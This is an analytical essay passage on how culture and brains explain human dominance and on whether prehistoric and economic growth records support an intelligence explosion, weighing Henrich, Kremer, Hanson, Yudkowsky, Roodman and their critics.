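Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 to look for the North West Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in Central Inuit territory. All 129 men died, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*, mostly from hunger and scurvy, in a place where Inuit families had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his whole crew survived the stay.

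In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The traditional preparation seems to remove much of the danger. After falling out with the Yandruwandha, the explorers gathered and pounded nardoo themselves, apparently without the full preparation, and grew weaker while eating large amounts of it. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha and was still alive when a rescue party arrived in September.

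These stories are imperfect evidence. Amundsen had six men with him and Franklin had 128, and it is far from clear that the island could have fed that many newcomers even if all of them had been expert seal hunters. Lead from tinned food may also have poisoned Franklin's crew. And people remember the expeditions that ended in disaster better than those that survived. The cases do show that intelligent adults can starve within a year or two in places where other people live well, but they leave open what the same adults could have worked out in 40 years.

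The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland give better evidence on that point. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Explorers who stayed there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and that their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the many fish in the local streams. They remembered that kayaks and bows had existed but could not make them.

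In about 1862 a party of Inuit from Baffin Island showed the Polar Inuit how to make the tools. The Polar Inuit took them up at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. They would hardly have adopted the tools so quickly if they had been of no use there. They had also grown up in the Arctic and had every reason to try to reinvent the tools themselves, so the excuses for Franklin's sailors don't apply to them. This is the strongest case for the cultural niche, though it concerns one very small community, and a larger one would have had more chances to produce an inventor.

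### A model of how groups lose skills

The Tasmanians lost more over a much longer time. People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) reports that one cave site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago, and that bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. He also reports that the Tasmanian tool kit had about 24 items when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these plus hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

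Tasmanians apparently also stopped eating fish about 3,800 years ago, although some archaeologists think the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Tasmanian stone tools, however, improved slightly.

Henrich built a mathematical model to explain how people with the same minds as their neighbours could lose valuable skills. Suppose that N people each try to copy the most skilled person in their group. A person's skill is z, which might measure how straight her arrows are, and the group's average skill is z̄. Copying is imperfect, and two numbers describe how:

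- α (alpha) is the usual loss. The most common result is a copy that falls short of the expert by α.
- β (beta) is the spread. It is large when learners make very different things of the same lesson.

Henrich assumes that the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Most learners do worse than the expert, and a few do better through luck or a good idea. The average result is higher than the most common result by β times ε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577.

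Two steps give the change in average skill. The best of N people drawn from this curve is, on average, β ln N above the group's mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The expert's skill is therefore z̄ + β ln N. Everybody then copies the expert and lands, on average, α − βε below that level. The new average is z̄ + β ln N − α + βε, and subtracting the old average leaves the change per generation:

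Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The loss from poor copying pulls skill down, while the advantage of having a better expert to copy pushes it up. A larger group has a better expert. A wide spread also helps, because it produces more lucky successes. Skill neither rises nor falls when the two sides balance, and solving for N gives the smallest group that can keep the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A skill with α/β = 6 needs about 227 learners (e^5.423), and a harder one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,674 (e^7.423). Henrich estimates that Tasmania, with a population of 4,000, had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given craft. He excludes children, the elderly and one sex, because men and women did different work.

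| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 1,000 learners | Change with 4,000 learners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 227 | Gain of 1.5β | Gain of 2.9β |
| 8 | 1,674 | Loss of 0.5β | Gain of 0.9β |

In Henrich's model, a group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving its simpler skills while losing its harder ones. This matches Tasmania, where stone tools got better and bone tools vanished. Henrich assumes that innate ability is the same everywhere, so the model produces a large difference in technology without any difference in intelligence.

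But group size has only a weak effect, because the limit on which skills a group can keep grows with the logarithm of its size. A group of 1,000 learners can keep any skill with α/β up to about 7.5, and with 4,000 the limit is 8.9. Shrinking from 4,000 learners to 1,000 therefore endangers only the skills between those two limits.

### Objections to the model

The anthropologist Dwight Read criticized the model in 2006. He thought it unrealistic that every learner could find the most skilled person on the whole island. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) agreed, but argued that dropping this assumption would strengthen his case. If learners can only find the most skilled person nearby, the effective group is smaller and skills disappear more easily.

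Read also considered such high values of α/β implausible. Henrich asks his readers to imagine a grandmaster archer who scores 150 and trains 1,000 beginners, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. With α = 120 and β = 20, the ratio is 6. The best of the 1,000 should score about 180 and become a better grandmaster than the last one. In a class of 10, the best student would score only about 88, and the next class would learn from her.

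A more damaging objection is that children in many small societies learn crafts mainly from their parents. Henrich extends the model so that only a proportion p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, and finds that change slows down but the minimum group size stays the same. This result holds only if children match their parents on average. If copying a parent instead loses as much as copying an expert, half of all learning comes from parents, and the spread of skill does not change, then the minimum for a skill with α/β = 6 rises from 227 learners to roughly 51,000. Few prehistoric populations could then have kept any hard skill.

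The lopsided curve also matters, because going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 raises the expected best result by about 1.8 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) under a Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.6 under an ordinary bell curve. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) presents a version of the model with divided populations and realistically small social networks. In that version, population size had little effect on average skill in a wide range of conditions, and copying errors and the number of people each learner could observe usually mattered more. This weakens the claim about headcounts more than Henrich's broader idea, since he defines N as the number of people who effectively learn from one another.

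### Testing the effect of group size

In Read's view, climate and the effort of practice made simple tools a sensible choice for the Tasmanians. Henrich counters by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived on similar food in a colder climate. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools, and also had nets, fishing spears and several kinds of harpoon or barbed spear. Henrich adds that a Tasmanian who has never seen a boomerang can't know whether learning to throw one is worth the effort.

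He then tested the climate explanation statistically. For each of a sample of foraging peoples, he counted the parts in their most complex tools for getting food. Temperature explained half the variation, with more complex tools in colder places. Based on temperature, Tasmania should score 27.4, but it scores 7. The Tiwi, who live on islands north of Australia and had very little contact with the mainland, score 6 against a predicted 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt, another island off the north coast, kept in touch with the mainland and score about as predicted.

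The Andaman Islanders score higher than predicted, although they live 80 miles off the coast of Asia. Henrich suggests they had outside contact, based on a few mentions in Chinese, Japanese and Arab writings. He may be right, but he says the evidence is limited. He also chose the measure of complexity after seeing Read's analysis, so the test is less independent than it looks.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in ten Pacific island societies. They counted the kinds of tools each used for fishing and gathering seafood before industrial technology arrived. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds. Tonga had 17,500 people and 55 kinds, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Islands with ten times as many people tended to have roughly twice as many kinds of tools, and the pattern remains if Hawaii is left out. There are exceptions, such as the Trobriand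 Islands, where 8,000 people had fewer kinds than the 1,500 on Tikopia. The sample is also small, and the causation might run in the other direction, with more tools letting an island feed more people.

An experiment can rule out that last possibility. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) assigned 366 men to groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made one or the other over 15 rounds, and could look at what others in their group had made. In larger groups, the designs deteriorated less, players improved them more often, and both were more likely to survive. Because the experimenters set the group sizes, size was the cause. But a game played by 16 people for an afternoon is weak evidence about whether 4,000 people keep more skills than 1,000 over many centuries.

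Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded in a 2016 review that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They argued that models like Henrich's produce the effect only under implausible conditions, and that archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with their predictions. Early humans were hunter-gatherers, and studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no link between population size and tools. The links tend to appear among people who farm, like Kline and Boyd's islanders.

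The critics seem to have the stronger case against population size as a general explanation of prehistory. But the cultural niche explanation doesn't require population size to matter. Even if a community's size has little effect on how much it remembers, the Polar Inuit still could not reinvent the kayak.

### What biology contributes

The brain is still important. Human brains have about three times the mass of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages have evolved separately for some six million years. The clearest evidence that the difference matters comes from chimpanzees raised in human homes, who were surrounded by human culture but absorbed very little of it.

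In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son Donald, treating the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned some things faster than Donald, including how to obey simple requests, but never spoke. Another couple, Keith and Catherine Hayes, later spent years teaching a chimpanzee called Viki to talk, and she learned about four words. Chimpanzees lack the vocal control for speech, so later researchers tried gestures, with more success. *The Evolution of Intelligence* reports that captive apes have learned basic sign language and can do simple arithmetic. But no chimpanzee has mastered a trade or taught a class, and Boyd and colleagues themselves write that chimpanzees "cannot be socialized to become humans".

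The long history of the hand axe may support the same conclusion. *Homo erectus* had a brain about three-quarters the size of ours and at least twice the size of a living ape's. They taught or copied how to make the hand axe, a fairly demanding stone tool, yet its design hardly changed in over a million years. Perhaps their brains let them pass on a technique but rarely improve it. Small and scattered populations could also explain the lack of change, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the home-raised chimpanzees.

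Gua may have lacked general reasoning ability or a narrower talent for learning from others. Boyd and colleagues favour the second explanation. They note that chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys easily outdo opossums, but none of these animals lives in nearly as many habitats as humans do. Flexible thinking varies by degrees across species, while the ability to build up culture seems to differ sharply between humans and all other animals. This is a good argument, but a gradual increase in reasoning could also have had a sudden effect once it passed some threshold.

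Either way, children are born able to learn from other people in a way that chimpanzees are not, and Carlsmith lists learning and communicating among the abilities that make up intelligence. The cultural niche is therefore partly a claim about which kind of intelligence matters. It counts against the idea that a lone genius could invent everything, but it is consistent with the claim that humans dominate because of what their brains can do.

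Brains and culture also shaped each other. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, start from an ape ancestor that was already highly intelligent and had learned to use some tools. In their account, culture then changed the species, for example by lengthening childhood. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and attributes advanced human thinking largely to evolutionary pressure to pass on culture well. The benefits of a bigger brain are more likely to outweigh its drawbacks when there is more worth learning, and bigger brains let people retain more useful knowledge for others to learn.

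Researchers have trouble separating causes in a loop like this. Stout warns in *Human Brain Evolution* that brain size, body size, lifespan, diet and group living all vary together across primates. If one of them appears to be the main cause in a statistical test, that may only be because researchers can measure it more accurately than the others.

### Why neither gets a percentage

One could ask how much of human control over the environment is due to brains and how much to culture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wild chimpanzee's control over its environment is 1 and a modern human society's is 100.

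| | Chimpanzee brain | Human brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no accumulated culture | Wild chimpanzee: 1 | Person without inherited knowledge: 1 |
| Human culture | Chimpanzee raised in a human home: 1 | Human society: 100 |

If we start with a wild chimpanzee and add the human brain first, control stays at 1. Adding culture then raises it to 100, so culture seems to deserve all the credit. If we add culture first, the brain seems to deserve all of it. Neither order is more correct. Averaging them would give each 50 per cent, but that would be true of any two things that are useless apart, so we learn nothing from it about brains or culture.

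Percentages would make sense if the effects of the brain and culture simply added up. If a human brain alone raised control from 1 to 34, culture alone raised it from 1 to 67, and both together raised it to 100, then a third of the gain would come from the brain and two-thirds from culture, whichever was added first. The evidence from the explorers and the home-raised chimpanzees suggests that reality is much closer to the first table. The top right-hand cell is the least certain, because nobody has observed a healthy group of humans without any culture. Franklin's sailors had plenty of culture, but most of it was useless on King William Island.

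A difference between two particular cases can still have one main cause. The Polar Inuit of 1861 had the same brains as their grandparents, so lost knowledge explains why only the grandparents had kayaks. Gua and Donald had nearly the same upbringing, so biology explains why only Donald learned to talk. Modern humans and wild chimpanzees differ in both biology and inherited knowledge. The third premise of the argument from human dominance is that humans have control because they are more intelligent. It is therefore true if it means that chimpanzee minds could not have gained that control, but the evidence is strongly against it if it means that human minds would have gained control whatever knowledge they inherited.

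## Reading human history for evidence of an intelligence explosion

We can't infer much about how fast control can grow from knowing whether brains or inherited knowledge gave it to humans, and Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about speed. Long before anyone could test that claim on machines, writers looked in human history for the same pattern of improvements speeding up further improvements.

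### A growth equation

Let I be a level of ability and t the time in years, and suppose that

dI/dt = c·I^k

The left-hand side is how much I rises per year. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent k measures how much present ability helps with further improvement. If k is 0, present ability doesn't help, and I rises by the same amount every year. If k is 1, I rises by the same percentage every year, like money in a savings account. If k is more than 1, the percentage keeps rising.

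Suppose c is 0.1 a year and I starts at 1. For k = 0.5 the solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)², which reaches 2², or 4, after 20 years. For k = 1 the solution is I = e^(0.1t), which reaches e², or about 7.4, after 20 years. For k = 1.5 the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², which becomes infinite at year 20 because the bracket reaches zero.

| Year | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
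| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being true by year 20. The first row matters more for studying history. After five years the highest figure is only about 14 per cent above the lowest, so someone with rough measurements couldn't tell slowing growth from a coming explosion. A long record separates the curves much better, which is one reason to go back to prehistory.

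Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, c·I^(k−1). So k is above 1 if this rate rose as the level rose, and below 1 if it fell. Most writers who argue from history are trying to estimate k, although few of them put it that way. They can't measure I directly, so they use brain size, population or economic output instead.

### Returns on better brains

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the argument from human evolution. The unknown quantity is what Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability an agent gains by using what it has to improve itself. He compares it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. About 0.6 per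 cent of the neutrons came out with a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew the difference because he understood uranium atoms, and he could not have learned it from a graph of earlier neutron counts. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands minds that well yet.

He then describes three ways that machine intelligence could go. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain takes exponentially more effort than the last. If a machine puts in a million units of work and gets back the base-10 logarithm, it gets 6 units. Reinvesting those raises the total to 1,000,006, whose logarithm is about 6.000003, so the machine has practically stopped improving. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually adds to an economy that already grows by a steady percentage. In an "intelligence explosion", a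 machine rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware, and the gains come back fast enough to produce bigger ones. These correspond roughly to k below 1, k near 1 and k above 1.

Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more time to keep producing smarter human ancestors, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the much smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Fairly modest changes in brains seem to have made these ancestors much more capable. People have also never been able to use their new abilities to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all made people more capable, but nobody could use them to make neurons faster. An AI could make the equivalent improvement to itself, so he expects its growth to be far steeper than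 ours.

He admits in a footnote that his version of the evolutionary timeline is "incredibly oversimplified". A bigger problem is that the timeline doesn't measure k. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains, with little help from the ancestors themselves. So the fossils may show that better brains were not very hard to find, which counts against the fizzle, but they can't show that a better brain is better at finding the next one. Brain size shows no sign of acceleration either. *Australopithecus* had a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, about a third the size of ours, and *Homo erectus* reached about three-quarters. The increase from *Homo erectus* to us was therefore smaller than the increase from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it took nearly as long.

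Yudkowsky also devotes a section to a selection effect. Only a species that became intelligent can ask how it did so, so our own lineage may make the process look easier than it usually is. His argument would be seriously weaker if later gains in intelligence had needed much more time, or much stronger selection, than earlier ones. It would also be weaker if bigger brains had repeatedly failed to change behavior. The hand axe, which hardly changed in a million years, is a mild example of such a failure.

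Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans rose suddenly but denies that this implies AI will too. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for finding food and getting on with other chimpanzees, not for technology. If nobody has ever worked on an ability, small changes may improve it enormously. For example, a car maker who has only ever cared about fuel economy could probably add a lot of top speed in the first year of trying. But AI developers are trying to make useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to build slightly less useful systems before very useful ones.

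I think Christiano's objection explains chimpanzees well and our more recent ancestors less well. They depended on stone tools for over two million years, and selection presumably favoured those who were good at making and copying them. The tools improved very slowly, which is about what Christiano would predict for an ability under selection. But his objection doesn't explain the burst of progress in the last 10,000 years, which came without much change in brains.

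A sudden leap in an ability would count against Christiano if AI developers had worked hard on that ability for years, but not if they hadn't been aiming at it. His objection is therefore awkward to apply to language models, which developers first trained to predict text rather than to do research.

### Growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson debated the idea of an intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson thought that growth could become extremely fast, but that it would be spread across a whole economy rather than happening inside one machine.

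Hanson's evidence is the history of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes that history as a few periods of steady percentage growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson fitted the data in two ways. The first adds exponential curves together. The second includes an extra number for each transition that sets how sudden or gradual it is.

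| Mode | Doubling time, first fit | Doubling time, second fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

For comparison, he estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the 550 million years before that.

In the growth equation, k is 1 within each of Hanson's modes, so growth feeds on itself only in that a bigger economy adds more each year. The acceleration comes from rare changes, such as farming, that raise c more than a hundredfold. Hanson points out that some part of an economy is often growing much faster than the rest, but it nearly always slows down as the size of the whole economy limits it. Rarely, it transforms the economy instead, and everything starts to grow at the new pace.

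Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether improvements spread. Hanson expected AI systems and firms to trade with and copy one another, as farmers and manufacturers had, so that none got very far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that one system able to improve itself could get far ahead of everyone else. The past fits Hanson better here. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal of power from it, but other countries copied its machines within a few generations. It would count against Hanson if one small group had made such a transition and kept the gains to itself. However, whether others can copy a machine's techniques may depend on how well its owners can keep secrets.

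If the next growth mode is faster than industry by a factor similar to those of earlier transitions, its doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson took this seriously but did not treat it as a firm forecast. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

Hanson tested the method by leaving out data from after 1900. The first fit predicted that world product would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The second fit, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold growth. The first result is impressive, but Hanson already knew how the century had gone when he designed the model.

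The years since he wrote the paper make a fairer test. In the second fit, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, so his formula gives a growth rate equal to the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5 per cent a year, or a doubling every 12.5 years. World output took 19 years to double from 2000 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*), so growth was about a third slower than Hanson's preferred model implies. This counts against the 6.3-year figure, and therefore against the forecast of doubling in weeks, but it doesn't refute the idea of growth modes.

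### Population and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offers a reason for growth to accelerate without any jumps. In his account, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, builds the model in three steps:

1. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1. Land is fixed, so each extra person adds less than the one before.
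2. Population grows whenever people have more than they need to live on, and keeps growing until income per head falls back to that level. This makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so the growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology.
3. Everybody has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody else can use it. Technology therefore grows at a rate g·p, where g is inventiveness per person.

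Putting step 3 into step 2, the growth rate of population is g·p/(1−α). Multiplying by p gives the yearly increase:

dp/dt = [g/(1−α)]·p²

Twice as many people should grow at twice the percentage rate, so k is 2. Nobody in this model gets any smarter.

Kremer's population series starts with 125,000 people a million years ago and rises to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 1.6 billion in 1900. The growth rate also rises, from less than 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent between then and AD 1, and to about 2 per cent in the 1960s. On average, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. When Kremer estimated the exponent k from the data instead of assuming it, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4.

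The rising seas that isolated Tasmania also separated other groups of people around 10,000 BC, which gave him another test. If ideas come from people, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
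| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

Kremer ranks these four regions by technology in the same order as by land area. The chance of the orders matching by luck is 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island, a tiny island near Tasmania whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, lowers it to 1 in 120.

This is a good test, because people in the Americas could not have copied the Old World's inventions. But four or five regions are not many, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had most of the large animals that people could tame. The model predicts the ranking correctly but not the actual densities. When Kremer sets it to match the density of the Old World, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the real figure. Tasmania may also have been more densely populated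 than Australia, as the range in the table shows, although Kremer attributes this to Australia's deserts. Vaesen's review found that studies of hunter-gatherers mostly show no link between population and tools, so the model may be least reliable for hunter-gatherers, the people who matter most here.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) makes a much stronger claim about this pattern. It says that economic progress followed a nearly straight line pointing to infinity in the early twenty-first century, and that a Roman or even an ancient Egyptian economist with the right data would have predicted this. We can check this claim with Kremer's population figures. If k is 2, then p = C/(D − t), where C is a constant and D is the year when population becomes infinite. Two population figures are enough to find D. The last row uses a 2023 population of 8.06 billion.

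| Figures used | Population (millions) | Year of infinite population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3000 and 2000 BC | 14 and 27 | 920 BC |
| 1000 BC and AD 1 | 50 and 170 | AD 420 |
| AD 1 and 1000 | 170 and 265 | 2790 |
| 1000 and 1500 | 265 and 425 | 2330 |
| 1500 and 1800 | 425 and 900 | 2070 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 900 and 1,625 | 2020 |
| 1900 and 1960 | 1,625 and 3,019 | 2030 |
| 1960 and 1990 | 3,019 and 5,333 | 2030 |
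| 1990 and 2023 | 5,333 and 8,062 | 2090 |

The Egyptian would have expected population to become infinite around 920 BC. Two points are a crude basis for a forecast, and Slate Star Codex was discussing output rather than population. But estimates of ancient output are largely population estimates, so the Egyptian would hardly have done better with output. The forecasts are stable only from about 1800 to 1990.

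*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds much the same by fitting curves to the whole record. Population grew by a roughly steady percentage until 3000 BC, then gradually accelerated. A curve that fits the data up to 1700 doesn't reach infinity until the year 3130. Growth then became much faster and followed the k = 2 pattern until about 2000, when it began to fall below that pattern. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels. That looks more like a jump of the kind Hanson describes than like one law holding throughout history.

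In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation like Kremer's and predicted, somewhat jokingly, that population would become infinite on "doomsday", Friday, 13 November 2026. The date was von Foerster's birthday, and Time reported that he didn't really believe the prediction. Later fits of his equation disagree on the exponent. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives a range that corresponds to k between 2 and about 2.4, and reports that the equation has fit increasingly poorly since the late 1970s.

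Kremer explains the slowdown by arguing that people eventually have fewer children as they become richer, so better technology no longer brings more inventors. This reconciles his model with the recent data, but it also means that the k = 2 pattern depended on people having more children when they had more food. Some earlier periods are harder for him to explain. Between AD 200 and 800, a population of about 190 million grew by 0.024 per cent a year, whereas between 4000 and 3000 BC a population of only 7 million grew nearly three times as fast. Kremer attributes such gaps to plagues, wars and other shocks that even out over long periods. He would be wrong if large populations kept growing no faster than small ones for thousands of years.

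### One law or several

Roodman's model lets each of these shocks affect later growth. He criticises Kremer's statistics because they add a random error to each period without letting it affect later periods, whereas a plague that delays an invention also delays everything built on it. Using world product since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates k at 1.55 and finds that output would most likely become infinite around 2047. In his model, the chance that this never happens is about 10^−69.

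A number like that isn't credible, because a statistical model's odds are calculated on the assumption that the model has the right form, and so leave out the chance that it doesn't. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. For him, the puzzle is why growth in income per person has been so steady since 1820, at about 1.7 per cent a year in the United States, and he notes that economists have no good theory of this.

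Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. If the hypothesis is right, the Industrial Revolution continued an existing trend. Otherwise, something special happened around 1800, and there is less reason to expect growth to speed up again just because the economy gets bigger. In a reply posted beneath the paper, Roodman objected that strict proportion (k = 2) isn't the important question, because output still goes to infinity for any k above 1 if the trend continues. Garfinkel agreed that this was a fair criticism.

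Kremer's own tests don't settle whether there was a break. He found no clear sign of one in 1800 with his full series, but a version that stops in 1960 can show one. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past, which seems about right to me. Growth clearly sped up over the last 10,000 years, but it is much less clear whether it did so smoothly or in two or three jumps. Forecasts depend heavily on the answer, because under one smooth law further growth should bring further acceleration, whereas if there were jumps, forecasters have to say what the next one will be.

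The most recent data don't support the smooth version. In his post *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting in AD 1. The first took 1,000 years and the next 600, and by 1975 a doubling took only 15. The one after that took 20 years, and the next has taken longer.

### Better technique without better brains

In Kremer's model, inventors never become more intelligent, which may be close to the truth. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and the like. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. People also differ more in techne than in intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg therefore expect that if machines overtake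 human techne, the transition will be prolonged rather than explosive, and they think human organisations could keep the machines under control.

How much people differ in ability affects how long a machine would take to overtake them all. Suppose a machine starts at the level of the least capable person and its ability doubles every year. It would catch up with the most capable person in two years if that person is four times as capable as the least, and in about ten years if the difference is a thousandfold. But a machine whose growth was accelerating could cross even a wide range quickly, so the argument can't rule out an explosion without already assuming that growth is slow. Machines that went from beginner to better than any expert within months, across many practical kinds of work, would be strong evidence against the argument.

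Yudkowsky accepts much the same fact, that human brains stayed roughly as they were while technology improved, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that if people achieved so much without being able to improve their own brains, an AI that could improve its own might achieve much more. We can't use the historical record to decide between them, because it contains no period in which people could improve their own brains.

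The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the growth assumption more directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that sustained, accelerating self-improvement is an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence, and that what we know about research counts against it. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, it takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate as it did in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up all the others, and computers' need for energy and materials can limit growth. In several fields, including chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance.

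Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, gives some evidence for this side. He found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain, rises by roughly the same amount each year rather than the same percentage, across countries and periods. For productivity, k would then be about 0. The yearly amount did increase around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his findings are compatible with occasional jumps of the kind Hanson describes. But between the jumps, he finds no sign that higher productivity made further gains larger.

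An explosion can still happen if ideas get harder to find. Kremer works out what happens if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and so a shrinking percentage. If α is about two-thirds, population still grows at a rate proportional to p^(2/3), and k is about 1.67, because the growing number of inventors more than makes up for the growing difficulty. Roodman makes a similar point about falling returns to research. So Thorstad's argument about ideas works only if the number of researchers can't keep rising fast enough to make up for the difficulty, and copying AI researchers might raise that number very quickly.

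Luuk's (2026) argument about slow steps is harder to answer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* illustrates it with a simulation in which agents search for discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing what to test, but each test takes the same time for every agent. Suppose one in ten hypotheses is useful. An agent that recognises the best one 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses will pick a useful hypothesis in 19 per cent of its attempts. An agent that recognises it 90 per cent of the time will pick a useful one in 91 per cent. The second agent is only 4.8 times as fast, and it could never be more than 9 times as fast, however rare useful hypotheses were.

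In Luuk's simulation, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, but only 9.4 when each took 1 unit. This result depends partly on his setup, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and his agents can't invent quicker tests, which real scientists often do. Testing time would still limit progress on anything that needs slow physical experiments, but this bottleneck is much weaker for software.

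Thorstad would have to change his mind if the same amount of research effort kept producing larger gains for years because earlier research had improved the researchers themselves. AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own work, and these measurements are far more direct evidence on this question than prehistory is.

### Faults that these estimates share

There are very few independent cases. Human-level minds evolved on Earth once, and industry started once and then spread. Farming began separately in several places, but the same change in climate probably helped all of them. Hanson has only three earlier jumps in the speed of growth from which to estimate how much faster the next mode of growth will be. One of these, from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters, may not be the same kind of change as the other two.

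The studies also share data. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. DeLong (1998) built his estimates of world product on Kremer's population figures. Hanson used DeLong's estimates, and so did AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. These four studies may therefore agree because they all rely, directly or indirectly, on the same atlas. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) documents some of these links and adds that the economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500.

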